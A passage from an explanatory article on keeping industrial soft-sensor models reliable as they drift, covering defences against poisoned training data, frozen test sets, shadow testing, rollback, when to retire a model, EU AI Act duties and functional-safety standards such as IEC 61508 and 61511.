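Retraining also gives an intruder a way to change the model. Altered readings in a historian affect every later version trained on them, though not a fixed model that has finished training. NSA recommends cleaning the data before every training run, removing suspicious values, and stopping the run if the database fails a check of its digital certificate. It also suggests adding more good data to outnumber the bad, and combining several models in case the bad data affects only some of them.

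Filtering out unusual readings can conflict with the purpose of retraining. After a plant changes its feedstock, genuine new readings look unusual, so the filter may delete the data needed to update the model. Combining models also gives little protection if they were all trained on the same altered records.

### Frozen test data, offline tests and rollback

Before a retrained model goes into service, engineers should compare it with the old one on data that neither was trained on. NSA says such checks are necessary whenever new data enters a model. Part of the test data should stay the same from version to version. If that part covers every product grade, summer and winter, and some known faults, it can reveal conditions that the new model handles worse than the old one, which an average over last month's data would hide.

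A good model can also fail a frozen test set. The laboratory results from the old feedstock follow $y = 2x + 5$, and a model that has correctly learned the new feedstock predicts 3 ppm too high for every one of them. Engineers therefore need to label each part of the set with the plant conditions it covers and decide which of them could return. They also need a recent test set for the new conditions.

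Next, the operator should run the new model beside the old one without letting the new one control anything. Suppose the old model reads 3 ppm too low, the new one is correct, and laboratory results scatter by 2 ppm. After nine results, which take three days, each model's average error has a standard error of about 0.7 ppm, so the 3 ppm difference is clear. Three days of steady operation don't show how the new model behaves during a start-up, so the limits on its output should stay in place.

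If the new model performs badly, the operator needs to be able to roll back to the previous version. This means restoring the old parameters together with the scaling constants, list of inputs and drift detector alarm limits that match them. Rollback only helps if the update caused the problem. If the plant has changed permanently, the previous version had already drifted, so conventional control is the better fallback.

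### When to replace or retire a model

If a model keeps failing for the same reason, the plant may need a different kind of model or a new instrument. An analyser that measures the contaminant in the feed would fix the soft sensor more reliably than retraining it again.

A rough calculation can show whether the model is still worth keeping. The soft sensor allows the plant to run at 22.5 tonnes an hour instead of a cautious 21, a gain of 36 tonnes a day. If an undetected change of feedstock spoils 12 hours of production, the plant loses 270 tonnes. Assuming that a spoiled tonne costs as much as an extra tonne earns, it takes seven and a half days of normal running to make up for each failure. The plant should therefore keep the soft sensor if it changes feedstock twice a year, but if it changes every week, it should retire the sensor or give it an input that identifies the feedstock.

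### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act treats some models in OT as high-risk, including those that serve as safety components in managing or operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One of the Act's examples is a system that monitors water pressure. A soft sensor that helps a chemical plant run closer to a purity limit would normally fall outside this category, because chemical production isn't on the Act's list.

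The duties for this category were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028.

Three sets of duties bear directly on drift:

- Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. They must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system.
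- The system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and keep it throughout its life. The instructions must declare that level. Where appropriate, the provider must also protect the system against data poisoning.
- The provider, usually the supplier, must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. The operator must monitor it too, and must suspend its use and tell the supplier if it may present a risk to health or safety.

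The Act sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on drift, so a supplier could declare a low level of accuracy and meet it. The duty to suspend use makes a workable fallback more important, because a water company can't stop supplying water while a supplier retrains its model.

Retraining can have legal consequences, because a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the rules. For a system that continues to learn in service, changes don't count as substantial if the provider planned for and documented them at the first assessment. An operator that makes a substantial modification can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. A utility that buys such a model should therefore ask which updates the supplier's assessment covers before its engineers retrain the model.

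### What functional-safety engineers do about models that change

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must act correctly to prevent an accident, such as the interlock that stops an overheating reactor. Its main international standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Under IEC 61511, engineers have to analyse how a proposed change to a safety system could affect safety, get authorisation, and test the system again, so a model that retrains itself every night doesn't fit this procedure.

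The reason is partly statistical. Engineers rate a safety function by how rarely it fails when the plant needs it. At the second of the four levels, SIL 2, a function that acts only occasionally must fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, it has to succeed $n$ times in a row, where

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 300$$

A reactor that trips three times a year would take a century to provide that many demands. Engineers normally rely on design analysis and component failure data instead, but both are hard to apply to a neural network. Simulation can supply enough demands if the simulator is realistic. Either way, evidence about one version of a model doesn't automatically apply to the next.

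The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. By contrast, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, describes ways to use AI in or around safety functions. One is to let an AI system control the equipment while a safety function that contains no AI keeps the equipment within safe limits.

That arrangement suits models that drift, because engineers can retrain the model as often as the evidence justifies while the interlock at 200 °C stays as it was when they last tested it. They still have to check that the retrained model doesn't trigger the interlock more often, because the safety case usually assumes a certain number of demands on it a year.
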